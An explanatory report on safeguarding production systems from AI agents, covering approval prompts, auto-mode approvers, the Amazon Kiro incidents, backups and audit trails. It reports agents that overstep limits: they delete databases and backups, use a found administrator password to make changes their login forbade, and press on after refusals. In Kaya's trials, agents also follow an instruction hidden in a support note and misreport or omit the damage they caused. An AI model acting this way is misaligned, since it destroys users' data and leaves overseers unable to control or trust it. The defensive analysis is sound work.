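The testers had no code or customers at risk, so engineers guarding their own systems would probably do better. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing approval prompts with an automated check. The drop during long sessions fits reports of fatigue, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

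Yan (2026) measured a much higher rate in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the user's request. The study's 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions overreached, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

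Each of Yan's requests described the action in plain language, and participants had a reason to stay alert because more than a third of the requests should have been refused. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among many technical ones. An operations agent's requests are more like those Anthropic's testers saw.

Yan gave another group a model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The model referred all seven overreach actions, but participants approved 46% of them. Sorting requests better therefore doesn't help much if the reviewer approves the overreaching ones.

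In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything". People are probably less careful than these self-reported figures suggest. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, so people may still review serious requests carefully if they don't get too many others.

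*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its opening example, the reviewer answers carefully when one guard asks for approval five times, but by the three-hundredth routine request from another guard, the reviewer is ready to approve a malicious one. Suppose the theatre's agent performs 200 tasks a month with 20 operations each. Requiring approval for every operation would produce 4,000 requests a month, with the handful that could hurt customers mixed in among thousands that couldn't.

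A refusal may not stop the agent either. An interviewee of Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex. Codex then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. If the theatre refuses to let its agent delete a table, the agent's database login should also lack permission to delete it.

### What the approver needs to see

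*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the approval was automatic. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in that script, which the prompt doesn't show.

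An approval prompt could show a command's effects instead of its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an automated approver that receives a short report of what a command does in a sandbox. In one test, a user asked for a database migration that also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to decide whether to allow each action, allowed the command because it did exactly what the user had requested. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration.

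The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record of the command's activity. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. The migration is a hand-picked example with a tiny database, and a trial run at the theatre would need a realistic copy of the orders. But a person could use the same kind of report, since an engineer who reads "deletes 214,000 reservations from production" is more likely to stop than one who sees only the name of a script.

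### Does formal approval make changes safer?

Operations teams were arguing about the value of approval long before they had agents. Many companies send changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that decides whether they may go ahead. The 2019 report from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google, found that approval by a board or senior manager slowed delivery. It found no evidence that formal outside review lowered the share of changes that fail. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, reached the same conclusion from surveys between 2014 and 2017.

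DORA's explanation is that slow approval makes teams save up changes for large releases, which are riskier. The findings are correlations, though, and some companies set up a board because their releases were already failing. That would make boards look less useful than they are.

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), from the British regulator the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), draws on records of more than a million production changes that financial firms made in 2019. Change-review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. Some boards rejected none all year, which makes it hard to tell whether they read the requests. Major changes led to an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes, but major changes are more complex and might have failed even more often without a board.

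Firms shortened the approval process for emergency changes, and only 1.5% of those changes caused a new incident. This is weak evidence against approval. The FCA notes that an incident was often already open, so staff may not have logged another.

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, that automated tests catch ordinary mistakes, and that teams flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. The research behind this advice predates agents. DORA's latest annual report, from 2025, covers AI in software development generally. According to Google Cloud's summary (2025), the report found that AI adoption goes along with less stable delivery. Google Cloud attributes this to more changes reaching teams that lack strong testing and fast feedback. DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, reported that many organizations' change failure rates had changed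 by three percentage points or more in the second quarter of 2026, against an industry benchmark of 4%.

Neither source separately covers agents that act directly on production. But if agents produce more changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets less attention. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests written partly by AI were merged faster, and with fewer comments, than those written by people alone. The changes may have been simpler, or the reviewers may have looked less closely.

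### Standing approvals and "don't ask again"

Many developers have already turned off many of their agents' approval prompts. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. Such a rule removes nearly all of the approval requirement, because a Python script can run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, as Grigorev's did when his agent deleted the DataTalks.Club database. These figures cover all kinds of coding, much of which doesn't touch production systems.

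Operations teams also relax approval more formally through standing approvals, which permit certain actions in advance, as the theatre does for restarts. Microsoft advises customers to run Azure SRE Agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, find the patterns they always approve, and switch those to Autonomous. Salerno and colleagues point out that people may keep approving something because they are tired or in a hurry, so a run of approvals doesn't show that the actions were right.

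The theatre should therefore check how the approved actions turned out. Even a perfect record may be too short to show that the agent is reliable. If the agent proposed 12 restarts in four weeks and all 12 were correct, its true error rate could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate might be acceptable for restarting one of two servers, but not for changing the structure of the orders database.

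People may also avoid deciding in advance when they have the chance. Yan asked a third group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked for permission to overreach, they approved it two times out of three. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on each action separately.

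Yan's experiment wasn't designed to explain the difference, but writing the rules may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the danger. The "never" rules still blocked all 31 overreach actions they covered, without requiring anyone's attention.

### A model as the approver

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the original version handled an action:

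1. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder go ahead without a check.
2. A fast filter examines riskier actions, such as shell commands, and leans towards blocking them.
3. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again with more careful reasoning, which clears most false alarms.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way.
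5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. If no user is present, the session ends.

The approving model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. The agent therefore can't justify a bad command to the model, and instructions hidden in a log don't reach it.

Anthropic has published several measurements:

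| Test of auto mode | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what staff wanted | Missed 17% |
| The commands planted in the study of 1,053 testers | Missed 11%, while the testers missed 86% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7%, down from 12% |

In the study with testers, people caught only six commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so manual approval would have added almost nothing to the automated check.

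Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified an action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Grigorev did agree to let his agent destroy resources with Terraform, because he thought the state file listed only duplicates. A model that can't see tool output would have had little chance of detecting that the file listed the live database, though it might still have blocked the command as destructive.

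File edits are another gap. An agent can change a Terraform file inside its project folder without a check, which matters if a pipeline applies the file automatically. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous operations scenarios. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, many of them carried out through such edits.

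Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Testers in one study missed most of the dangerous commands, but they were approving a stream of routine prompts, whereas an engineer who reviews two production changes a week can read each one properly.

### Amazon's two accounts

A team can also lose an approval step without changing its approval settings. If the theatre's senior engineer can change production without a second person's approval, an agent running with that engineer's role can too.

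Something similar may have happened at Amazon in December 2025. The Financial Times, as summarized by GeekWire, reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

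Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also says no customer asked about the event. The newspaper described a second incident involving AI tools, but Amazon denies that it affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

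The two accounts of the December event are compatible, because an agent can use an overly broad role to delete something that an engineer would have left alone. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did or what was wrong with the role. Amazon afterwards added safeguards including "mandatory peer review for production access", which suggests that one person could previously get that access alone. The phrase could mean that a colleague reviews each change or only that a colleague approves the access.

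*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) covers a series of outages in March 2026 at Amazon, which had been pushing its engineers to adopt AI tools. Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that reference was removed before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

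Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the one that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says its own systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

Accounts conflict over whether Amazon requires extra approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, says that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for all such changes. Amazon denies adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" that requires two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. If that rule applies whether or not the engineer used AI, Amazon could be adding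 reviews while truthfully denying a rule aimed at AI users, but the published accounts don't settle the matter.

In the March incident that Amazon acknowledges, there was already a person in the loop, who trusted the agent's advice. A colleague who knew that the wiki was out of date might have caught the mistake. But extra review requires people who have time to do it. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says that some people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one anonymous engineer's opinion, but sending every AI-assisted change to senior staff would put more pressure on reviewers. DORA also warns that adding approvals after failures tends to make releases larger and riskier. Limiting the extra reviews to critical systems for 90 days reduces this risk.

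In October 2026, Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026) says in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that outcomes matter most, not which tools engineers use. This may weaken the incentive to use an agent for a job just to be seen doing so.

### Which approvals are worth the wait?

An approval is worth its delay if p × c × L is greater than D. Here p is the chance that the request is harmful, c is the chance that the approver catches it, L is the loss this would prevent, and D is the cost of waiting. With invented figures for the theatre:

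| Request | p | c | L | Expected saving | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | 1 in 10,000 | 14% | $500 | Less than 1 cent | 25 cents for ten seconds of an engineer's time |
| Drop a table in production | 1 in 20 | 60% | $40,000 | $1,200 | $15 for ten minutes |

The theatre should stop requiring approval for log searches, even if each approval took no time instead of ten seconds, because every pointless request makes the approver a little less likely to read the next one. For the same reason, approvers start to click through requests to read data, run tests or edit files on the agent's own branch. Permissions and a later code review control those actions better.

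Approval is worth the wait for changes that are rare, hard to reverse and easy to describe, if the approver knows the system and didn't request the change. At the theatre, these include changes to the orders database's structure, to networks and to permissions. They also include refunds and messages to customers, which an approval rule covering only infrastructure would miss. The theatre can approve restarts in advance, because its restart program limits the damage from a wrong one. The theatre forbids the agent from deleting the production database, so that action needs no approval process.

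The theatre can also measure c for its own staff. Every few months, an engineer could send the approver a convincing request to delete something important, set up so that approving it does nothing. If the approver approves it, the theatre should cut the number of requests or show their effects more clearly before relying on that approval step again.

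## Can an agent's mistake be undone?

If an approver allows a harmful deletion, the operations team has to recover the data. It can prepare by delaying deletions, turning on a setting that blocks them, or keeping copies of the data. Teams used these protections before they had agents, but now they also have to check which ones an agent's credential can switch off. At DataTalks.Club, a single request deleted both the database and its snapshots.

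### Delaying or blocking a deletion

Soft delete hides a resource immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period. Abdelwahab says Railway responded to the PocketOS deletion by applying its dashboard's 48-hour wait to deletions made through its API, and by delaying the deletion of backups.

Abdelwahab had explained the wait earlier, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. Railway marks the volume with a deletion time, emails the administrators, and wipes the data after 48 hours unless somebody cancels. In the code he published, the wait applied only if the request included a delay flag, a user and the number of the change. If any of these was missing, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab doesn't connect this code with the PocketOS deletion, but it is a risky default. A safer program would wait or refuse the request if anything was missing. The code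 also allowed a signal to end the wait early, so customers should find out whether an agent's token can send one.

Soft delete at the volume level doesn't help if an agent logs in to the database and deletes rows, because the volume itself hasn't been deleted. When an agent does delete a volume, somebody has to notice in time to restore it. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume at 18:00 on Friday and nobody restores it, the data is permanently gone by 18:00 on Sunday.

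Deletion protection makes the provider reject any request to delete a database. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, it is on by default for RDS databases that customers create in the web console. A database created with Terraform may not have it. Anyone with permission to modify the database can turn the protection off with one command, and doing so causes no outage that would alert anyone. As with an Azure lock, an agent with that permission needs only one extra command to delete the database, so an organization-wide ban on deletion is stronger.

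### Snapshots and logs

A snapshot is a copy of a database at one moment. The theatre can restore one to recover from almost any damage to the data, including deleted rows and wrong prices, but it loses the record of anything customers did after the snapshot.

Suppose the theatre's only backup is a snapshot from 02:00, and an agent deletes the database at 23:00. These are roughly the times at DataTalks.Club. The theatre loses up to 21 hours of writes, or up to 840 orders at 40 an hour. Grigorev reports that all the homework assignments were visible after AWS restored his database, but he doesn't say whether the answers students submitted that day were recovered.

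Point-in-time recovery closes most of this gap by also saving the database's log of changes. RDS uploads this log every five minutes, according to AWS's support article on slow restores. To restore a database, RDS loads a snapshot and replays the log up to the moment the customer chooses. The theatre would choose a time just before the deletion and lose about five minutes of writes, or three or four orders. Teams that run their own PostgreSQL servers can use the same method, but they have to turn on log archiving themselves.

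The amount of data lost is separate from the time it takes to restore the service. AWS's *How do I avoid the long point-in-time recovery period* lists the size of the snapshot restore and the quantity of logs among the causes of a slow recovery. With continuous logs, the theatre no longer loses the 21 hours of orders, but it has to wait while RDS replays them:

| Backups before the 23:00 deletion | Orders lost | Work needed to restore |
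|---|---|---|
| Snapshot at 02:00 | Up to 840 | Load the snapshot |
| Snapshot at 02:00 and continuous logs | 3 or 4 | Load the snapshot, then replay 21 hours of logs |
| Snapshots at 02:00 and 14:00 and continuous logs | 3 or 4 | Load the later snapshot, then replay nine hours of logs |

If the restore takes three hours, the theatre uses more than four months of its error budget, even though it loses almost no orders.

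The table assumes that the backups survive, which on RDS depends partly on the deletion request. Whoever sends the request chooses whether to take a final snapshot and whether to keep the automated backups, which include the logs. If the sender declines both, RDS keeps only manual snapshots and any automated backups that the theatre had copied to another region. An agent trying to free up resources quickly could easily decline both.

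An agent with the right permissions can also delete the backups that Amazon RDS keeps. AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* gives a single command that removes one. RDS can keep automated backups for up to 35 days, but anyone allowed to modify the database can set that period to zero, which turns them off.

AWS warns that customers can't recover automated backups deleted with a database. On the same page, it advises anyone who deletes a database by accident to contact AWS Support at once, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. Grigorev seems to have benefited from this. The theatre shouldn't include recovery through AWS Support in its plan, since AWS doesn't promise that it will work.

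A read replica is a poor substitute for a backup because it copies row deletions almost immediately. It can still help if an agent deletes the whole database instance, because RDS then turns each replica in the same region into an independent database that the theatre could start using.

### Backups that the agent can't delete

An immutable backup is one that nobody can change or delete before a set date. On AWS, a customer stores backups in a vault and locks it in one of two modes. In governance mode, anyone with the right permission can remove the lock, so an agent with an administrator's key could do so and then delete the backups. In compliance mode, the customer has a grace period of at least three days to remove the lock. After that, AWS says, neither the account's root user nor AWS can delete a backup early.

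Even in compliance mode, AWS deletes the vault's contents 90 days after someone closes the AWS account. Users can also share locked copies of some kinds of snapshot with outsiders, so the lock doesn't keep the data private. The lock is also irreversible, so if someone sets a backup's retention period to "Always", the theatre pays for that backup for as long as it has the account. An engineer should set up the vault, and no agent should be able to choose the retention period for backups it adds.

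The theatre can also send copies to a second AWS account where no agent has a role. The production account may add copies there but can't delete any. Even an agent with an administrator's key for production then has no power over the copies, and they survive if someone destroys everything in the production account.

| Safeguard | What it covers | What it misses | Could an agent's credential remove it? |
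|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | Deletion of a volume or database through the provider | Deleted or altered rows | Yes, if it can end the wait early or use a route without one |
| Deletion protection | Deletion of the whole database | Deleted tables and rows | Yes, if it may modify the database |
| Snapshots | Any damage to the data | Writes since the last snapshot | Yes, if it may delete snapshots |
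| Point-in-time recovery | Any damage within the retention period | The last few minutes of writes | Yes, by deleting the backups or setting their retention to zero |
| Immutable backups | Any damage, and early deletion of the backup | Writes since the last copy | In governance mode, with the right permission; in compliance mode, not after the grace period |
| Copies in a separate account | Any damage, and loss of the production account | Writes since the last copy | Only if it also has access to that account |

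None of these helps if the theatre notices the damage too late. If an agent corrupts the addresses of customers who rarely buy tickets, and nobody notices for 40 days, every backup from the past 35 days contains the corrupted addresses. The theatre should therefore keep a few older copies, such as one a month for a year.

### What DataTalks.Club added

Grigorev began adding safeguards while he was still waiting for AWS to find his data, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He created backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so destroying the infrastructure no longer removes every backup. Some are in S3 with versioning on, which keeps earlier versions of a file when someone deletes it. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform's configuration and AWS, and he moved the Terraform state file to S3 so that it no longer depends on one laptop.

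He also tests a restore every night:

1. At 2 a.m., AWS makes its usual automated backup.
2. At about 3 a.m., a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. A second program counts the rows in one table to check that the database works.
4. The system stops the new database, so Grigorev pays only for its storage, and deletes the previous day's copy.

The test also gives him a recent copy that he can start quickly. But counting the rows in one table doesn't show that the other tables are complete. The theatre could improve the test by comparing the newest order in the copy with the newest order in production at the time of the backup.

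Grigorev acknowledges that someone can still turn off both kinds of deletion protection from the command line. He doesn't mention a separate account for the backups, so someone with a single administrator's key may still be able to delete everything. The program that removes the previous day's copy needs permission to delete a database, and the theatre would have to limit that permission to the test copies. Grigorev has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, which probably protects him more than the deletion settings do.

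### An experiment on nine databases

In November 2026, Kaya and colleagues published the most detailed test so far of what an agent's mistakes do to a database and what it takes to reverse them. They built a synthetic shop with production and staging data, and marked every fiftieth production record as protected. Their main measure was whether any protected record was still missing or wrongly altered after they tried the database's own recovery methods.

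The first part involved no AI. A script made 22 kinds of mistake, such as dropping a table, deleting every row or running a staging cleanup on production. It ran them on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite under five permission set-ups:

- the login that the vendor's quick-start guide provides, usually an administrator's
- a least-privilege login that can edit rows but not drop tables
- the quick-start login behind a simple list of forbidden commands
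- the same login behind a stricter list
- the least-privilege login behind the stricter list

The script repeated each combination with and without the minimum backup that the vendor recommends.

One mistake didn't apply to these four databases. With the quick-start login and no backup, most of the others caused permanent loss: 17 of 21 on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on MySQL and on MariaDB, and 15 of the 17 possible on SQLite. With the minimum backup, none caused permanent loss. Kaya and colleagues treat this as a check that the vendors' recipes work. They took the backup immediately before the mistakes, with no customers writing in between, so the test had no equivalent of the theatre's 21 hours. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the backup didn't remove an administrator account that the script had created by mistake.

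In the second part, live agents did ordinary jobs, such as freeing disk space or tidying up staging, that contained a hazard. Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials on nine databases, with six small open-weight models on a single laptop. None of these trials had a backup, so the experiment doesn't show how often a backup restores data after an agent's mistake.

With the quick-start login, the rate of permanent loss ranged from zero in 432 trials on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Agents damaged data on Cassandra in 62 trials, but by default Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes, which reduced the number of trials with permanent loss from 68 to 17. Kaya and colleagues added the recovery test after seeing their first results, and they recovered the data within seconds of the damage. An engineer who took more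 than eight minutes to notice a dropped ClickHouse table could not have recovered it this way.

In more than half of the trials with permanent loss (215 of 392), the only thing destroyed was a backup copy of the orders table, which was stored beside the original. In one task, the user told the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the backup. In another, agents that needed disk space deleted the backup because it was the easiest thing to remove. A team that keeps its only backup in the agent's working area can expect to lose it this way.

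The least-privilege login helped much less with the original records than with the backup copy:

| Database | Trials with any permanent loss, quick-start login | Same, least-privilege login | Trials that lost original records, quick-start login | Same, least-privilege login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
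| MongoDB | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each figure is out of 432 trials, or 431 for ClickHouse with the quick-start login. SQLite is missing because it has no user accounts.

On Valkey and Kafka, the least-privilege login blocked the commands that had caused nearly all the damage, such as the one that empties a whole Valkey database. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, it still let agents delete rows, which most applications need to do. A third of the losses of original records on MySQL, and about half on PostgreSQL, came from an instruction to delete cancelled orders that was hidden in a support note. In the disk-space task, some agents that weren't allowed to drop or empty a table deleted its rows instead. The theatre's investigating agent can't delete data because its login is read-only, but an agent that has to correct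 orders would need a backup as well as a narrow login.

The stricter list of forbidden commands stopped all the scripted mass updates, while the least-privilege login allowed them. But the same team wrote both the list and the scripted mistakes in the same week. Neither safeguard stopped the script from running a cleanup meant for staging on production, because the login could legitimately use each command in it.

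Kaya and colleagues had also hidden an administrator's password in an application table. Agents with the least-privilege login used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, or 0.6%. The rate was low mostly because agents seldom came across the password. They saw it in only 106 trials and used it in nearly a quarter of those. In 18 of the 24 trials, they made a change to the table structure that the user had requested but the login didn't permit. Two of the 24 ended in permanent loss.

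Three of the study's seven hypotheses met the standard that Kaya and colleagues had set in advance, and each comes with a qualification:

| Hypothesis | Result | Why to read it with care |
|---|---|---|
| The same scripted mistake causes different permanent losses on different databases | Failed | Only 1 of 21 mistakes differed, but the script covered only four similar databases |
| Least privilege prevents more damage than a list of forbidden commands | Met for one of nine types of damage | It won on structural changes, which the login forbids by definition |
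| The minimum backup prevents permanent loss | Met | The backup was perfectly up to date |
| Attempts at damage vary more between databases than between models | Met | The measure counted deletions that users had asked for; a fairer count on the hazardous tasks was inconclusive |
| A restricted agent uses an administrator's password that it finds | Failed | In the task designed for this, no agent found the password in 288 trials; the 24 uses came from other tasks |
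| Agents leave out or misreport the damage in more than a quarter of cases | Failed narrowly | The rate was 23%, mostly because agents ran out of turns before reporting |
| Agents follow a hidden instruction equally often on every database | Failed | Agents often never read the note, and there were too few trials to show equal rates |

The exact loss rates probably won't apply elsewhere. Kaya and colleagues tested no leading commercial models, and the small models they tested could barely operate Kafka, MongoDB or Valkey. On Valkey, every connection opened the production database by default, so 23 commands meant for staging emptied production. The team had also cleared MySQL's change log, which might have allowed some recovery. The trials for each database repeat about a dozen tasks, so they provide much less evidence than 432 independent tests would. No person independently checked the automatic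 scoring. The team makes a database tool and sells a related product, though it released its records and code.

The experiment also left out deletions through a cloud provider, which is how DataTalks.Club and PocketOS lost their data. Its most useful results are about things a team can check on its own system, such as whether the database takes a snapshot before dropping a table.

### Restoring old data without erasing new work

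An agent's mistake usually damages only part of a database, while customers keep using the rest. Suppose an agent deletes 300 reservations from a theatre's database at 23:00, and an engineer notices at 23:40. If the theatre restores the whole database to its 22:59 version, it recovers the reservations but loses every order placed since then.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, showed on a small scale that undoing an agent's change can erase later work. They had an agent's tool edit a file, made a second, legitimate edit, and then tried to undo the first. Restoring the saved file erased the later edit every time. A merge that compared the versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file for a person to resolve when both edits were on the same line. In a small database, they undid the creation of a table by dropping it, which returned the database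 to its state before the agent started but also deleted a row that someone had since added to the table.

The documented way to undo a step can also be incomplete. When Waghmare and Sufi reversed a Git commit made in the middle of a merge, they recovered the files but not Git's record of the unfinished merge. They chose these cases to expose such problems, so the results don't show how common the problems are.

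The theatre should restore the 22:59 version as a second database next to the live one. After checking whether anyone has bought the affected seats since 23:00, it should copy only the 300 reservations across. It shouldn't rely on the agent to list what it deleted, because in Kaya and colleagues' trials, at least a fifth of the agents that did damage left no usable account of it. An engineer can get a reliable list by comparing the two databases.

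### What a backup can't reverse

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have saved the earlier state, the person or agent doing the repair must be able to put it back, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A backup satisfies only the first. They sort actions into five classes, here with examples from the theatre:

| Class | Example at the theatre | Suggested rule for an agent |
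|---|---|---|
| No effect | Read the response times | Act alone |
| Restorable | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell someone |
| Compensable | Rent an extra server, then cancel it and pay for the hour | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Remove an engineer's access | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Email 5,000 customers | Never act alone |

People can disagree about which class an action belongs in. Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings, with an AI suggesting most of the answers, and agreed with 75. The theatre can still use the classes to consider, for each new tool, what would happen after a mistake and who would have to repair it.

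If an agent posts customers' addresses in public, the theatre can delete the post, but people who saw the addresses may remember them. It can follow a false cancellation email with a correction, though some customers will already have changed their plans. Software rarely helps with such repairs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory over long periods, found that few systems could reverse their own internal decisions and even fewer could reverse outside effects such as payments.

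Downtime can't be undone either. Customers who couldn't buy a ticket on Friday night may have gone elsewhere, and the staff have lost the hours they spent on the repair. Antipov reports that after the July 2026 deletion, the developer had to rebuild the site and refill the database even though most of the data was recoverable.

Restoring a database can be dangerous if it erases records of payments or refunds. Suppose an agent wrongly refunds 200 customers at 22:57, and the theatre restores its database to 22:55. The payment company has sent the money, but the restored database has no record of it, so the theatre might refund some of the same customers again. Anyone who bought a ticket after 22:55 has paid for a seat that the database now lists as free. The theatre should keep sales and refunds closed until an engineer has compared the restored orders with the payment company's records.

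## How can a team establish what an agent did and on whose authority?

After recovering the 300 deleted reservations, the theatre's engineer has to find out why the agent deleted them, or it may do so again. Suppose a colleague had asked the agent to clear out test reservations. The agent treated any reservation without an email address as a test, but the box office often sells tickets at the counter without asking for the buyer's email address.

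An audit trail is a record of who did what, when and under whose authority, kept where the actor can't alter it. For this deletion, it should hold:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | The colleague, at 22:51 |
| Agent and version | The operations agent, its model and the version of its instructions |
| Delegated authority | Permission to remove test reservations, using the agent's own role |
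| Evidence consulted | A query that listed 300 reservations without an email address |
| Exact action | The SQL command that deleted them |
| Target | The reservations table in production |
| Approval | An engineer, at 22:58 |
| Result | 300 rows deleted |

Surapani and colleagues argue that a team should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let people contest it afterwards. In their review of 89 sources, they found few documented deployments that reliably did all three. The theatre's trail would show that the colleague delegated only the removal of tests and that the approver approved a broader action.

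### One deletion in three logs

No single log holds all eight items. Suppose the ticket shop runs on AWS and the theatre investigates problems with Azure SRE Agent, which can now work in AWS accounts through a connector in preview. The connector uses AWS's MCP server. The theatre has also given the agent a tool that sends SQL to the database. To delete the reservations, the agent fetched the database password from Secrets Manager and then ran the SQL command. With invented identifiers, the logs might look like this:

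| Time | Log | Entry | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:52 | Agent's session | A query lists 300 reservations | Thread 41 |
| 22:58 | Agent's session | An engineer approves the deletion | Thread 41 |
| 22:59 | AWS CloudTrail | The MCP server receives a request for the password | Request R3 |
| 22:59 | AWS CloudTrail | Secrets Manager returns the password to the agent's role | Shared event R3 |
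| 23:00 | Database | The login "orders_agent" deletes the rows | Database session 5512 |

Azure SRE Agent writes its session log to Application Insights, a monitoring store in the customer's Azure account. Microsoft lists nine types of event, including tool calls with their inputs and outputs, model calls with the model's name, and approval decisions. A thread ID links the events in one conversation, and a trace ID links the events in one request. The team has to record the version of its own instructions separately, for example by keeping them in a repository.

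CloudTrail logs activity in an AWS account. According to AWS, the MCP server's entry for each tool call includes a session ID, a request ID and an exact copy of the request's parameters. The server's subsequent call to Secrets Manager has its own entry, with "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com" in the invokedBy field. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog page, the agent uses a role named SREAgentRole, in a session whose name begins with "AzureSREAgent-".

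CloudTrail doesn't contain the deletion itself, because the SQL went straight to the database. The database's log contains the command only if the theatre has turned on statement logging, which is off by default in PostgreSQL.

A team's cloud logs may also be missing the agent's calls. AWS says that CloudTrail classifies calls made through AWS's MCP servers as data events, which a trail captures only if the customer turns them on. But an example in AWS's *Logging Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio MCP calls using Amazon CloudTrail* labels such a call a management event, which trails normally capture. The theatre should turn on logging for both kinds of event and check that a test call appears.

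Azure's activity log records changes to resources but usually not reads, according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*. Azure records requests to a database in separate resource logs, which are off by default. On Google Cloud, a team may also have to turn on Data Access logs to capture reads.

### Joining the logs

The two CloudTrail entries are the easiest to join. In AWS's SageMaker example, the shared event ID of the cloud call matches the request ID of the tool call that caused it. AWS doesn't explain why they match, and the IDs in the example are placeholders, so the theatre should confirm the match on a real pair of entries.

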